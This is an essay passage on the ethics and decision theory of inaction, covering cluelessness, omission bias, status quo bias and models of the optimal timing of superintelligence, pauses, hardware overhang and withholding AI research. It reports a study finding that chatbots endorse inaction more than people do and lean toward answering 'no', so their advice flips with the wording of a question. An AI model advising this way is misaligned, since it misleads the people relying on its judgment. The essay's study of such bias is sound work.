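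MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the distant effects of a drive can count as the driver's doing even if the causal chain is long and tangled. They imagine a magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. Someone who presses its button, knowing that a person in the front row will die as a result, has killed that person, however complicated the mechanisms are. They are also unpersuaded by the objection that the drive can't have made many future people worse off because those people wouldn't have existed without it. They expect that, for hundreds or thousands of years, some of the people the drive affects would have existed anyway.

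The driver could also point out that her trip made no particular person worse off in expectation. In response, MacAskill and Mogensen borrow a case about an ambulance whose computer makes it run over a pedestrian whenever that saves more patients. Everyone in town might be safer with this ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it. This is their least secure reply, because a vaccine with rare fatal side effects also kills a few people to save more, and most people accept vaccination programs.

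A further difficulty for the null action is that keeping still can itself do harm. Suppose an earthquake throws a man on top of a woman, who will suffocate unless he moves. If he stays where he is, he seems to kill her, not merely to let her die. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this case special, and they admit they aren't totally confident that their argument requires immobility. If it doesn't, they expect it to require something almost as unappealing, such as giving in to every impulse and never making a plan. A company with a dangerous model running on its servers may be in the man's position, unable to walk away and claim that it merely allowed the result.

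MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way out is to try to improve the far future directly. The benefit of groceries can't outweigh the long-run effects of driving to get them, but the benefit of work to prevent a catastrophic pandemic might, because it is also long-run. On this view, a person is permitted to do hardly anything else, and they accept that this makes morality extraordinarily demanding. It also has the odd consequence that research on AI safety is easier to justify than a trip to buy milk, which is the opposite of what a default of inaction would suggest.

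Someone who wants to keep the doctrine without that burden can limit it to harms that are foreseeable from the evidence. The doctrine then gives a good reason not to publish instructions for a weapon, but little help to a researcher who can't tell whether publishing would do harm.

### Leaving the status quo only for something clearly better

A person could favor inaction without thinking it morally special, because she doesn't trust her own probability estimates. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) builds a theory of choice on this distinction.

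Standard decision theory assumes that a person can compare any two options. Bewley dropped this assumption, known as completeness, and gave the person a set Π of probability distributions instead of a single one. She prefers option x to option y if and only if

E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π

where E_π[x] is the expected value of x according to the distribution π. If some distributions favor x and others favor y, she can't rank them. Bewley then added what he calls the inertia assumption: there is a status quo, and she leaves it only for an option that she prefers to it.

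Suppose that the researcher with the detection method asks two colleagues how likely it is that others would soon find it. One estimates *p* at 0.4 and the other at 0.8, and she takes both seriously. With the same invented payoffs as before, the expected values are:

| | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Delete the files | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Share privately with safety teams | +0.6 | +0.2 |

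We'll compare only publishing and deletion for now. Publishing is 2 points worse on the lower estimate and 2 points better on the higher one, so she can't rank them. If the status quo is that the method stays secret, inertia rules out publishing, and she deletes the files. But if a co-author has already scheduled the paper for Monday and she treats its release as the status quo, deletion becomes the new option. It isn't better on both estimates either, so the paper comes out. The probabilities and payoffs are the same in both cases, so her choice depends only on which outcome she treats as the status quo.

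Bewley's account of the status quo makes this reversal hard to avoid. In the first of his three versions of the assumption, the status quo is whatever the person was already planning to do when a new option took her by surprise, and that plan can involve any amount of action. A researcher who had planned to publish, and who then hears a new argument for secrecy, should still publish unless secrecy is better on every estimate. A colleague with identical beliefs and values who had planned to keep quiet should stick to that plan.

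Following inertia can also mean switching options. Private sharing has a higher expected value than both other options on both estimates, so she should switch to it whichever option she starts with. Because the expected values are linear in *p*, private sharing is also best for every probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality" and grants that it would be equally rational to choose an option that one can't rank against the status quo. He was interested in economic puzzles, such as why people don't insure themselves against losses of unknown probability and why wages are so rigid. Inertia has a practical advantage, since a person who chose haphazardly among options she couldn't rank might pay to switch from one to another and back again, losing a little each time. That is a good reason for her to stick to a plan, but the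 plan could be to publish rather than to do nothing.

A rival approach, by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, needs no status quo. It scores each option by its lowest expected value under any of the distributions, and the person picks the option with the highest score. Deletion then scores −2.2 and narrowly beats publishing, which scores −2.6, whether or not anyone has scheduled the paper. But the result depends heavily on which estimates she takes seriously. If the more pessimistic colleague had put *p* at 0.5, publishing would have scored −2.0 and won.

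Wang and Gilboa (2019), in *Rational status quo*, model a person who considers several theories, one of which is that her present choice is the best. She keeps that choice as long as her record of past cases supports this theory better than the others. On this model, a researcher could defend withholding a result by citing similar results that people withheld to good effect, but not merely by calling withholding the default.

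### When nobody can foresee the long run

The researcher above has two estimates about something that will happen within a few years, but nobody has comparable estimates of her paper's effects over the next few centuries. Lenman, and later the philosopher Hilary Greaves, asked whether people can ever tell which of two acts has the better consequences overall, given how much depends on such long-term effects. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

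Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give an example with numbers. A donor can either buy malaria nets or pay to grant wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child whose life they save, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future generations end up at −100 if humanity depletes its resources and at +50 if it doesn't. The probability of depletion is 0.3 if the donor grants wishes. Saving lives affects population growth, however, which could speed up technological progress or use up resources faster, so suppose that with the nets it could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. (Kollin and colleagues themselves put the lower limit at 0.3, but then the nets could never be better than the wishes for future generations.)

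Granting wishes therefore has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. Buying nets has an expected value of 10 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 50 = 30 if the probability of depletion is 0.2, and −60 if it is 0.8. So the donor can't rank the options, even though the nets do ten times as much good for the people she could identify. Kollin and colleagues pair this with a rule called maximality, under which a person may choose any option unless another is better on every distribution, so the donor may do either. Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that this rule is plausible and in tension with many of the rankings of good causes that effective altruists have proposed.

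The argument that a clueless person should refrain, because refraining adds no unknown effects, treats those effects as belonging to one option only. Let Δ (delta) be the long-run value of publishing minus that of withholding. If the researcher can say only that Δ lies between −1,000 and +1,000, then publishing instead of withholding changes the long-run value by Δ, and withholding instead of publishing changes it by −Δ, which lies in the same range. She can set withholding to 0 by making it the baseline, but this gives her no information about the future.

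The donation example makes the mistake easy to overlook. It assigns the wishes the same 0.3 probability of depletion that the world has anyway, as if only the nets could change the future. One could equally well fix the probability at 0.3 for the nets and say that nobody knows what will follow if children die without them.

Holden Karnofsky, a veteran of AI safety work, thinks the odds that such work helps are close to even. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) quotes a podcast in which he said the odds were worse than 51 to 49 and that he expected them to approach "50+ε%", where ε (epsilon) is a tiny amount, as people learn about more considerations. The article paraphrases him as seeing a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse.

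Stopping Karnofsky's work has no better odds than continuing it. If there is a 51% chance that his work leads to a better outcome than doing nothing, there is at most a 49% chance that doing nothing leads to a better one. Near-even odds also don't make the expected value small. With 1,000 at stake in each direction, a 51% chance of success gives an expected value of 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20. Karnofsky remains excited to work on AI safety. He suggests farm animal welfare or global poverty, neither of which is inaction, to people who want a smaller but more reliably positive effect.

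Jesse Clifton stepped down in January 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organization that tries to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explained that he had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether such work reduces expected suffering or adds to it. The others on his conceptual research team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not.

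Clifton changed jobs rather than concluding that he should do nothing. He took a part-time position at the funder Polaris Ventures, where he would lead grantmaking on animal welfare and help with grants related to AI. He thought his values were more likely to recommend animal welfare work than his previous work, but he wasn't confident that animal welfare work escapes the same problem. His case is evidence that cluelessness can lead a thoughtful person to change activities, but not that refraining is safer, and he doesn't appear to think it is.

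Clifton is also one of the people behind bracketing, a proposal for acting despite cluelessness. The idea is to set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide by the rest. Kollin and colleagues describe two versions:

- In bottom-up bracketing, the person asks of each beneficiary separately whether one option is better for them on every distribution. She drops everyone for whom the answer is unclear and adds up the effects on the others.
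- In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom, taken together, the comparison is clear, and follows the verdict of those groups.

Both versions favor the nets in the donation example with the lower limit at 0.2. It's then unclear which option is better for future generations, so they are set aside, and for the two children 10 is more than 1. The two versions disagree in a case with three people and an event whose probability the chooser can't estimate at all. Option A gives 1 to the first person, plus 10 to the second person if the event happens or to the third if it doesn't. Option B gives nothing to the first person, and gives 20 to the third person if the event happens or to the second if it doesn't. Whether or not the event happens, A produces a total of 11 and B a total of 20. But A is clearly better for the first person, and it's unclear which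 option is better for each of the others. Bottom-up bracketing therefore recommends A, and top-down bracketing recommends B.

Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up version for this reason. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), an essay written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defends it by arguing that moral reasons come from individual people. The first person has a clear complaint against B, while neither of the others has a clear one against A. The position is coherent, but it means giving up a guaranteed 9 units of welfare because nobody knows who would receive them. That seems a large sacrifice in decisions that might affect billions of unidentifiable people.

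Neither version makes refraining the default. Suppose the researcher knows that publishing would save other laboratories some money on training and is clueless about its effect on future generations. If publishing affects no one else, she should publish under both versions. Her reason to consider withholding was her worry about extinction, which bracketing excludes. Kollin and colleagues similarly argue that bracketing favors work on near-term problems over attempts to influence the distant future.

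A commenter on the forum version of *Bracketing Cluelessness* objected that people who bracket may never learn about the areas they set aside, and may lose influence over the most important problems to people who are willing to guess. People who refrain from acting because they feel clueless face the same risks, since refraining doesn't by itself make them less clueless.

### Is the preference for inaction a bias?

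Inaction may still feel safer. One possible reason is what psychologists call omission bias, a tendency to prefer harmful omissions to less harmful acts.

In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Participants stated the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. For someone who cares only about the child's survival, any rate below 10 in 10,000 is acceptable. Many participants set a much lower limit, averaging about 5 in 10,000. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000, and so would accept 3 extra deaths per 10,000 children to avoid causing any.

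Ritov and Baron found a similar reluctance to vaccinate when participants acted as policymakers deciding for many children. Participants were also more reluctant when they heard that the vaccine was dangerous only to a susceptible group, even though no test could identify its members and the overall risk was the same.

Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing could reply that these parents were following a principle. The reply is weaker here than in the case of the driver and the walker, because a single child bears both risks. A parent who refuses the vaccine leaves her child with the larger chance of dying, without protecting anyone from being sacrificed for someone else.

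Later work complicated this finding. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the way earlier researchers asked their questions could make people look more opposed to vaccination than they were. In their experiment, with 103 students and 192 other adults, clear majorities chose to vaccinate when the two risks were balanced. People's choices seemed to depend more on what they expected to regret than on a general preference for inaction, and expected regret led some to favor the vaccine and others to oppose it. Ritov and Baron responded in 2004 with new experiments that still showed omission bias on average, although some participants were biased toward action.

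In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman pooled 21 samples from 13 articles on omission bias. They found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, moderate by the usual standards, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgments of blame and wrongness than for decisions about what to do, and there were some signs that journals had favored positive results. So omission bias is probably real, but there is better evidence that it affects how people judge others than that it affects how they choose. A researcher might withhold a result partly because colleagues would blame her more for publishing something harmful than for not publishing something useful.

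Language models may be more biased toward inaction than people are. In the first of three studies published in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder presented 22 dilemmas to several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the people did. The second study, with 474 people, found the same pattern. It also found that most of the models leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. The third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, gave similar results.

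Comparisons between models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training is the likely source. The models studied are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a researcher who asks a chatbot whether she should publish might also ask it whether she should withhold, to see if it answers "no" to both.

People who want to do good can also be biased toward action. Karnofsky expects people to overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and choosing projects by their estimated value makes this worse. Suppose a person considers nine projects that would each do 1 unit of harm, and her estimates are off by −4, −3 and so on up to +4. She would estimate their values at −5, −4 and so on up to +3, drop the six that don't look useful, and start one of the three that do. A habit of refraining would protect her from this mistake. But she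 could also lower her estimates to allow for the error, which would rule out bad projects without making her turn down the very good ones.

In a 2006 article on human enhancement, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to detect status quo bias, a preference for the way things are. The test applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that both raising and lowering it would be bad believes the present level is about the best available, and owes an explanation of why that would be so, out of all the possible levels. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

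The test applies naturally to the pace of AI progress. Soares passes it easily because he thinks slower progress would be better. Someone who opposes both speeding up and slowing down has to explain why the present pace, which no one chose, is right. They might answer that a faster pace leaves less time for safety work and a slower one gives less careful developers the lead. That would explain their position, but they would still need evidence that the two dangers balance at today's pace and not at half of it.

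Bostrom and Ord accept several reasons for preferring the present level to a change in either direction. The change itself can cause losses even when the new level would be better, and it can carry risks that keeping the present level doesn't. A level produced by evolution or long adjustment may also be close to the best one. The last reason hardly applies to AI, where the present pace is a few years old and keeps changing. The other two can apply, so a person who welcomes neither a faster nor a slower pace isn't necessarily biased.

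The test also detects attachment to the status quo, which is different from attachment to inaction. In a field that moves this fast, a great deal changes even when someone does nothing, so keeping things as they are takes work. A yes-or-no decision also has no opposite direction to try, but the researcher can get around this by asking how long to keep her method private. If she opposes both adding six months to a planned delay and cutting six months from it, she should be able to say what is special about the planned date.

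## What delay costs and what it buys

To say what is special about a planned date, the researcher would have to know what would be lost and gained by waiting longer. It is hard to know how much withholding one result slows AI down, so suppose for now that it delays powerful AI by a year.

Delay harms the people who would have benefited from that AI. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and a system that could cure most diseases would save many of them. Others stay ill for a year longer. Humanity also faces another year of risk from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, without whatever protection better AI would give. Meanwhile, computer chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, which could make progress more abrupt once it resumes.

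In return, safety researchers get another year to work, and governments get another year to write rules and learn to enforce them. People can also gather more evidence from today's systems before anyone builds the next ones. These benefits depend on how people use the year. If nobody does any safety research during that time, the world mostly faces the same decision a year later.

### A break-even calculation

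Let D be the number of people who die in a year, N the number of people alive, and f the share of those deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. A year's delay then costs fD lives. If it also lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by Δ, it saves ΔN lives on average. So the delay pays when

Δ > fD / N

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. If AI would have prevented all of these deaths (f = 1), the threshold is about 0.76 percentage points. A one-year delay is then worth it if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, but not if it cuts the risk only to 9.5%.

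But f = 1 is extreme, since it requires AI to abolish death everywhere on the day it arrives. With f = 0.1 the threshold falls to 0.076 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300.

Counting deaths also gives a 90-year-old's death the same weight as a child's. Suppose AI would have saved people with 10 years left on average, while the average person has 40. Measured in life-years, the threshold for f = 1 drops to about 0.19 points. This correction disappears if AI can also reverse aging, because a 90-year-old who dies then loses as many years as anyone else.

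Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. If there would otherwise be a trillion future people (a made-up figure), the threshold for f = 1 falls to 0.006 points, and the deaths during the delay hardly affect the decision. What matters then is the chance that something else wipes humanity out while it waits. If b is the yearly probability of such a disaster that advanced AI would have prevented, and F is the number of future people, a year's delay pays when

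Δ > fD / (N + F) + b

Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year for b, which corresponds to about 10% over a century. He rounded this up from Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%. With his figure, the thresholds in percentage points are:

| Who counts | f = 1 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Also a trillion future people | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Carlsmith gets a similar range, from 0.1 to 1 point a year, and thinks safety work could quite easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades. That's a judgment, since nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the probability of extinction. The starting risk also limits how long delay can remain worthwhile. A total risk of 1%, for example, can't fall by 0.86 points in each of the next ten years. Carlsmith complains that advocates of restraint sometimes support it even at risks of 1% or less, without asking how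 fast the risk is falling.

### Bostrom's two papers

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and estimated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses the potential for 100 trillion human lives, even if people remain biological. But the settled galaxies could last for billions of years, so a delay wastes a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If the future lasts a billion years, for example, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about reducing extinction risk than about speed. He added that speed matters more to someone who counts only people already alive, because they will miss a wonderful future if they die before it starts.

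His 2026 working paper explores that second standpoint, known as a person-affecting view. It compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies

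(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The more useful model lets people choose when to launch. It has four inputs:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400.
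- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that probability. A reduction of 10% a year, meaning a tenth of whatever risk remains, gives r ≈ 0.105.

The launch time that maximizes expected life-years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. With a 50% initial risk and 10% safety progress a year, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, and another year would lower it by only about 2 points, which is too little to make up for the people who would die waiting. With an 80% initial risk, the wait is 13.8 years, and the risk at launch is again about 19%. The risk at which waiting is no longer worthwhile depends on the death rates and the speed of safety progress, not on the initial risk.

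Here are some of the optimal delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in remaining risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
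| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, the safety work is soon finished, and if there is hardly any, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the wait for a 50% risk and 10% progress rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if extra years matter somewhat less to people who already have many.

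He also doubts that safety work proceeds at a constant rate. Once a superintelligent system exists but nobody has deployed it, researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. He expects a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment. In many of his scenarios, it's even best to speed up the early stage.

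If that's right, a researcher who withholds a result today gains the less valuable kind of time. But the plan works only if somebody pauses at the end. Bostrom himself says it's unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. If competition rules out a long pause later, the months gained by delaying now may be the only ones available.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

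The death rate has a large effect on these results. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% a year is too high, and uses about 0.75%, which is roughly the share of people who actually die each year. Bostrom's rate comes from dividing one by 40 remaining years. For a delay of a few years Carlsmith's figure seems better, because most people alive today are far from the end of their lives. Over several decades it becomes too low, since the same people grow old. (A constant 0.75% would imply that they have 133 years left.)

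The next table applies Bostrom's formula to three yearly risks, with a 50% initial risk and 10% progress a year. The last row counts only the survival of humanity and assumes that superintelligence would end all other extinction risks.

| Yearly risk of waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 19% | 9 years |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's death rate) | 6% | 20 years |
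| 0.1% (Carlsmith's extinction risk) | 0.9% | 38 years |

So the same model can support a wait of nine years or of almost forty, depending on whose deaths count and how fast they occur. The longer waits depend on safety research removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for decades, which is optimistic. If it removes only 3% a year, the launch risk in the last row rises from 0.9% to about 3%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

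Bostrom left future generations for another paper, and Carlsmith calls ignoring them in this context "a morally glaring omission". Carlsmith also doubts that the model captures what living people want, because it implies they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone is. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he turns 65. According to Bostrom's analysis, older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger people, because they are less likely to live through a long wait. Bostrom allows that older people may disagree about the risk or care about their grandchildren.

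A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called its calculations technically correct but said they assume away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to cite the paper in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, and was working out one part of a more complex position. That's reasonable for a philosopher, but it means readers shouldn't take "launch now" in his tables as advice.

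Bostrom also says little about how likely people are to get much longer lives some other way, though he agrees that this could matter a great deal. He writes that if a treatment were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year delay might harm existing people less than a 10-year delay would now. He doesn't estimate the chance of such a treatment, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the tables that leave it out.

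### Would a pause backfire?

In the calculations so far, delay only moves everything back. Carlsmith thinks that under those ideal conditions a wise civilization would delay superintelligence by at least several years. His main doubts are about real pauses, which have side effects and which some people will try to evade.

Evasion limits how long a pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would run fewer experiments, but automated research could speed it up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could enforce a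 pause for at least a few years. He expects those first years to be the most useful for safety research anyway.

People often raise hardware overhang as a side effect of delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. Suppose the chips available to a laboratory double every year, and a rule freezes the size of its largest training run for three years. If the rule ends overnight, the next run can be eight times as large, and safety researchers face one sudden jump instead of three smaller steps. Withholding an idea could have a similar effect, since someone who rediscovers it three years later can immediately apply it to much bigger computers.

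According to AI Impacts, a jump can happen only if the restriction ends suddenly and progress can then catch up to roughly where it would have been. A government can avoid a sudden end by lifting the limit gradually. If it let the largest run double every six months, the laboratory in the example would take three years to catch up. It is less clear whether progress can catch up quickly. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for past cases of rapid catch-up growth, and AI Impacts answered "No". A reader objected that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, while AI may be held back by computing power, which gets cheaper even during a pause. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the precedents.

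Even if there is an overhang, the pause may still be worth it. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that opponents need to show both that most safety progress has to come from studying nearly superhuman systems and that the rebound would be fast enough to leave safety researchers further behind than if there had been no pause. Suppose a pause adds 12 months now and the rebound takes 4 months off the final, most dangerous stage, for a total gain of 8 months. The pause sets safety back only if a month in the final stage is worth more than three months now. Bostrom's burst of progress at the end makes that conceivable, but opponents would have to show it. Grace thinks the naive first guess about trying to slow some AI research should be "a strong 'probably'", and the burden she puts on opponents seems fair here.

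Yudkowsky and Soares reject the overhang argument more completely. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that growing more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve the alignment problem. They also note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is a good reason to distrust Altman's use of the argument, but it doesn't show whether overhangs are dangerous.

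The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument about surprise when he defended work on training models with human feedback, which makes them more useful. Without it, he argued, people would underestimate what AI can do, and progress would be more abrupt once they noticed. Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replies that a small speed-up early on has large effects later because progress is exponential. That holds only if the speed-up also makes later progress faster, for example by attracting investment. Otherwise, if capabilities double every year, a one-time 5% improvement brings every later milestone forward by about 26 days, however early it comes. Conjecture's better point is that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher reasoned as Christiano did.

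In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) doubts that a pause would help safety research. She expects the field to enter a "winter", in which false but plausible theories take hold because researchers have no new systems that could show they are wrong. This worry is serious for a pause that stops all experiments, but weaker for one that only stops companies from building more capable systems. Researchers would still have today's models, which are far more capable than those of 2023. Carlsmith wants any restraint to leave room for alignment research on actual AI systems, much of it done by AI.

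Bostrom lists more than a dozen other ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less scrupulous developers, or into the military if a ban exempts national security. If people call for a pause and don't get one, and no disaster follows, others may not listen to the next warning. He calls these dangers "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. He also accepts that even a failed campaign could have good effects, such as more money for safety work.

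Most of these dangers, like the concentration of power that worries Carlsmith, come from collective restraint or from campaigning for it. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead to pause, partly because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

### Keeping the choice open

A researcher who withholds a paper can still publish it later, but she can't withdraw a published method once others have copied it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why this matters in decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Someone who expects to learn more has a reason to put off the irreversible option, even if it looks slightly better on average today.

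We can return to the researcher's method with new invented numbers, counting today's prospects as zero. Publishing now has a 60% chance of doing good, worth +6, and a 40% chance of doing harm, worth −8, so its expected value is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = +0.4. If never publishing is worth 0 and these are her only two options, she should publish.

Now suppose that in a year she will know whether the method is helpful or harmful. If it's harmful, she keeps it private and gets 0. If it's helpful, she publishes it then and gets only +5, because its users have lost a year. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 5 = +3, much more than publishing now. Nearly all of that value comes from what she learns. If she will know no more in a year than she does today, publishing then is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.2, so she should publish now or not at all.

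Waiting can also do permanent damage. Suppose that, if the method is helpful, there is a 50% chance that during the year a company releases a dangerous model that the method would have caught. Score that outcome at −6. Waiting is now worth 0.6 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−6)) = −0.3, and publishing at once is better again, at +0.4. (Never publishing is worse than either, at −1.8.)

The deaths in the break-even calculation are irreversible in the same way, because ending a pause doesn't bring back the people who died during it. Carlsmith's extra year of extinction risk is a risk of irreversible loss for humanity as a whole, since extinction during a pause would also be permanent.

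In practice, people learn how risky a system is gradually. Bostrom models this with safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe usually fails, but one with a 20% chance passes four times out of five, so a pass does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even such crude tests improve the results in his model, because people launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after repeated failures. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results and haven't committed to a launch date.

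A pause that someone could lift at any time may in effect be permanent. Bostrom compares an endlessly extended pause to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding not to do it just yet. Similarly, a paper that its author plans to publish when she feels ready may never be published.

Pausing too early can also prevent a later pause that would do more good, because people may decide that pausing is pointless if nothing seems to come of the first one. Carlsmith particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", which means that countries and companies prepare to stop in case the evidence gets worse. For instance, they could work out how to inspect each other's data centers. This needn't slow anyone down today, and without it they may have no way to check that a later pause is real.

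## Estimating what withholding a result achieves

The calculations above assume a delay of a year, but withholding one paper delays AI by much less. How much less depends on how soon other people would find the same result, how soon it would leak, and how much it speeds up AI progress. The researcher also has to weigh the delay against what safety work loses while the result stays secret. She can only guess at all of these, but a simple model helps show which guesses matter.

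### How long the secret lasts

Suppose that other people find and publish her method at a constant rate r per month, and that it leaks at a constant rate l. If the two are independent, the secret lasts on average

1 / (r + l) months

All the rates here are invented. With r = 1/12, rediscovery alone would take a year on average, and with l = 1/24, a leak alone would take two years. With both possible, the secret would last 1 / (1/12 + 1/24) = 8 months on average. Half of such secrets would end within about five and a half months, and about 22% would last more than a year. The earlier table used the probability *p* that others would find the method soon. If "soon" means within a year, r = 1/12 corresponds to *p* = 0.63. The best guide to r is probably how long similar discoveries stayed secret.

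Better security extends secrecy less when others are close to finding the same result. In this example, stopping all leaks would keep the result secret for 12 months instead of 8. If others needed five years on average to find it, stopping all leaks would keep it secret for 60 months instead of 17.

The leak rate also depends on how many people know the method. If ten people know it and each leaks it at a rate of 1/24 a month, the secret lasts only 2 months. The payoffs in the earlier example do not include this drawback of private sharing.

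In practice she doesn't know r, but she learns about it as time passes. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that others are close behind and would need three months on average to find the method, or that hardly anyone is looking and they would need five years. With the same leak rate of 1/24, the secret lasts 2.7 months on average in the first case and 17 in the second, so she should expect about 10. If nobody has published after a year, the chance that others were close behind falls to about 2%, and she should expect the secret to last almost another 17 months. So a secret that has lasted a year may have longer to go than she expected at the start. But the rate can also rise as the field gets closer to the idea, or if a rumor that the method exists prompts others to look for it.

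The model also assumes that whoever finds the method publishes it, though a company might use it quietly instead.

### How much delay that buys

If the method makes all AI progress 1% faster, then in 8 months of secrecy the field makes 8 months' worth of progress instead of 8.08. The difference is 0.08 months, so withholding the method delays AI by about 2.4 days.

A 1% speedup is a lot for a single result. Paul Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top 10. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. If the researcher's method speeds up progress by 0.01%, withholding it for 8 months delays progress by 35 minutes.

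Even so, small delays can matter because so many lives are at stake. If a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the upper end of Carlsmith's range, then a delay of 2.4 days saves about 540,000 lives in expectation. The same delay would lead to about 41,000 deaths if AI would have prevented a tenth of all deaths. For a delay of 35 minutes, both numbers are about a hundredth as large. That would still be an extraordinary effect for one decision about one paper, so the shortness of the delay isn't a good reason to publish.

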